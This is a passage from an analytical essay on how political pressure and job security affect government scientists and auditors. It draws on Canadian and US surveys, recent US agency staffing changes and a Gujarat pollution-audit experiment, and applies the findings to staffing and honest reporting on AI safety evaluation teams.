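The problem was worse when the same group surveyed 16 agencies in 2018. It contacted more than 63,000 scientists and received 4,211 replies, a response rate of about 7 per cent. Roughly a fifth of those who answered the question said they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, without being told to. This is useful evidence that self-censorship happens, but it is almost no use for estimating how common it was, because so few scientists replied.

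A Canadian survey is more informative because the organisers repeated it. In 2013 the union for Canada's federal scientists invited more than 15,000 members to take part, and 26 per cent did. Of those, 90 per cent felt they couldn't speak freely to the media about their work. When the union asked again in 2017, after a change of government and of the rules on talking to journalists, the figure was 53 per cent. The union had an interest in the answer both times, and different people may have replied. But the fall is more believable than either percentage, because a bias present in both surveys would partly cancel out.

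Canadian government scientists had strong protection against dismissal in both years. Their fear of speaking seems to have depended much more on who was in power and on the rules about publicity. An evaluator with strong appeal rights could feel just as constrained if she needed a minister's permission to answer a question about her own report.

### American science agencies since 2025

The recent upheaval in American science agencies may eventually provide better evidence than surveys, but it doesn't yet. The nearly 118,000 employees lost by February 2026 include staff of all kinds, not just scientists, and the figure doesn't separate people who left under pressure from those who retired or found better jobs. Losing so many people may also reduce the amount or quality of an agency's work, even if everyone who remains feels free to speak.

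Schedule Policy/Career has affected far fewer scientists so far. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New UCS Rapid Analysis Highlights Further Damage to Federal Science* (2026) estimated that up to 816 of the roughly 8,000 workers moved in June were in posts that support science and technical work. The group published this one day after the order, so it is a rough upper limit. Many of the posts seem to be senior. McKenzie cites NOAA's chief of staff and two deputy directors for research at the National Institutes of Health as examples. Such people may not run experiments, but if they become cautious, they can influence what many other scientists study.

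No published study seems to have measured whether the schedule has changed what officials write, and six months would be a short time to do so. Researchers could use the postal study's method to compare posts on the list with similar posts that Trump left off it, before and after June 2026. They could start with Bednar's dataset of the listed posts.

They would have two problems that Aneja and Xu didn't. First, the administration chose these posts one by one, perhaps because of who held them, whereas a post office's size determined when it was reformed. Second, other rules were changing at the same time. McKenzie reports that, a few weeks before the order, the administration set out plans to make all federal workers sign non-disclosure agreements covering "confidential" information. If officials became quieter in the second half of 2026, it would be hard to tell which change caused it.

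### What carries over to AI testing teams

The findings on turnover probably apply best to AI safety staff. As an illustration, if a team of 40 evaluators had the postal turnover rate of 18 per cent a year, about seven people would leave annually, and a fall of a quarter would reduce that to about five. Those two people would matter more in an AI team than in a large post office, because they might be the only ones who know how to test a model for help with biological weapons.

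But the postal clerks left because politicians replaced them, while many AI evaluators leave for better-paid jobs at companies, which dismissal rules don't prevent. Such rules would greatly reduce turnover only in a unit where political pressure was already driving people out.

The findings on performance are harder to apply to AI safety staff. Postal managers could count errors because the addressee knew when a letter went astray. When an evaluator wrongly reports that a model is safe, there may be nobody who can tell. The postal errors were also honest mistakes that no politician wanted, whereas a minister may very much want a particular test to come out well. None of these studies measured whether officials' findings became less accurate under threat.

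The closest evidence comes from an experiment on private pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reported bad readings risked losing the client. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For those factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than those at the other factories to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

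This experiment is strong evidence that people change their findings to please whoever controls their income, and that they largely stop when that control ends. It is most relevant to proposals for AI companies to choose and pay their own auditors. It is less helpful for judging the value of job security alone, because it also introduced repeat measurements and, in its second year, extra pay for accuracy. The auditors may have become honest because of these checks and the fear of getting caught, or because they no longer feared the factory.

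A government could run a similar test on AI evaluation. It could plant known weaknesses in copies of an openly released model and mix those copies with ordinary models in the evaluators' normal work. Researchers would then compare how often permanent staff and staff awaiting a contract renewal reported the weaknesses. To capture the effect of fear, they would have to tell evaluators that some of the models belonged to a company the department was anxious not to offend. The teams at CAISI and UK AISI are each too small to produce a precise result, but several countries' institutes could pool their results.
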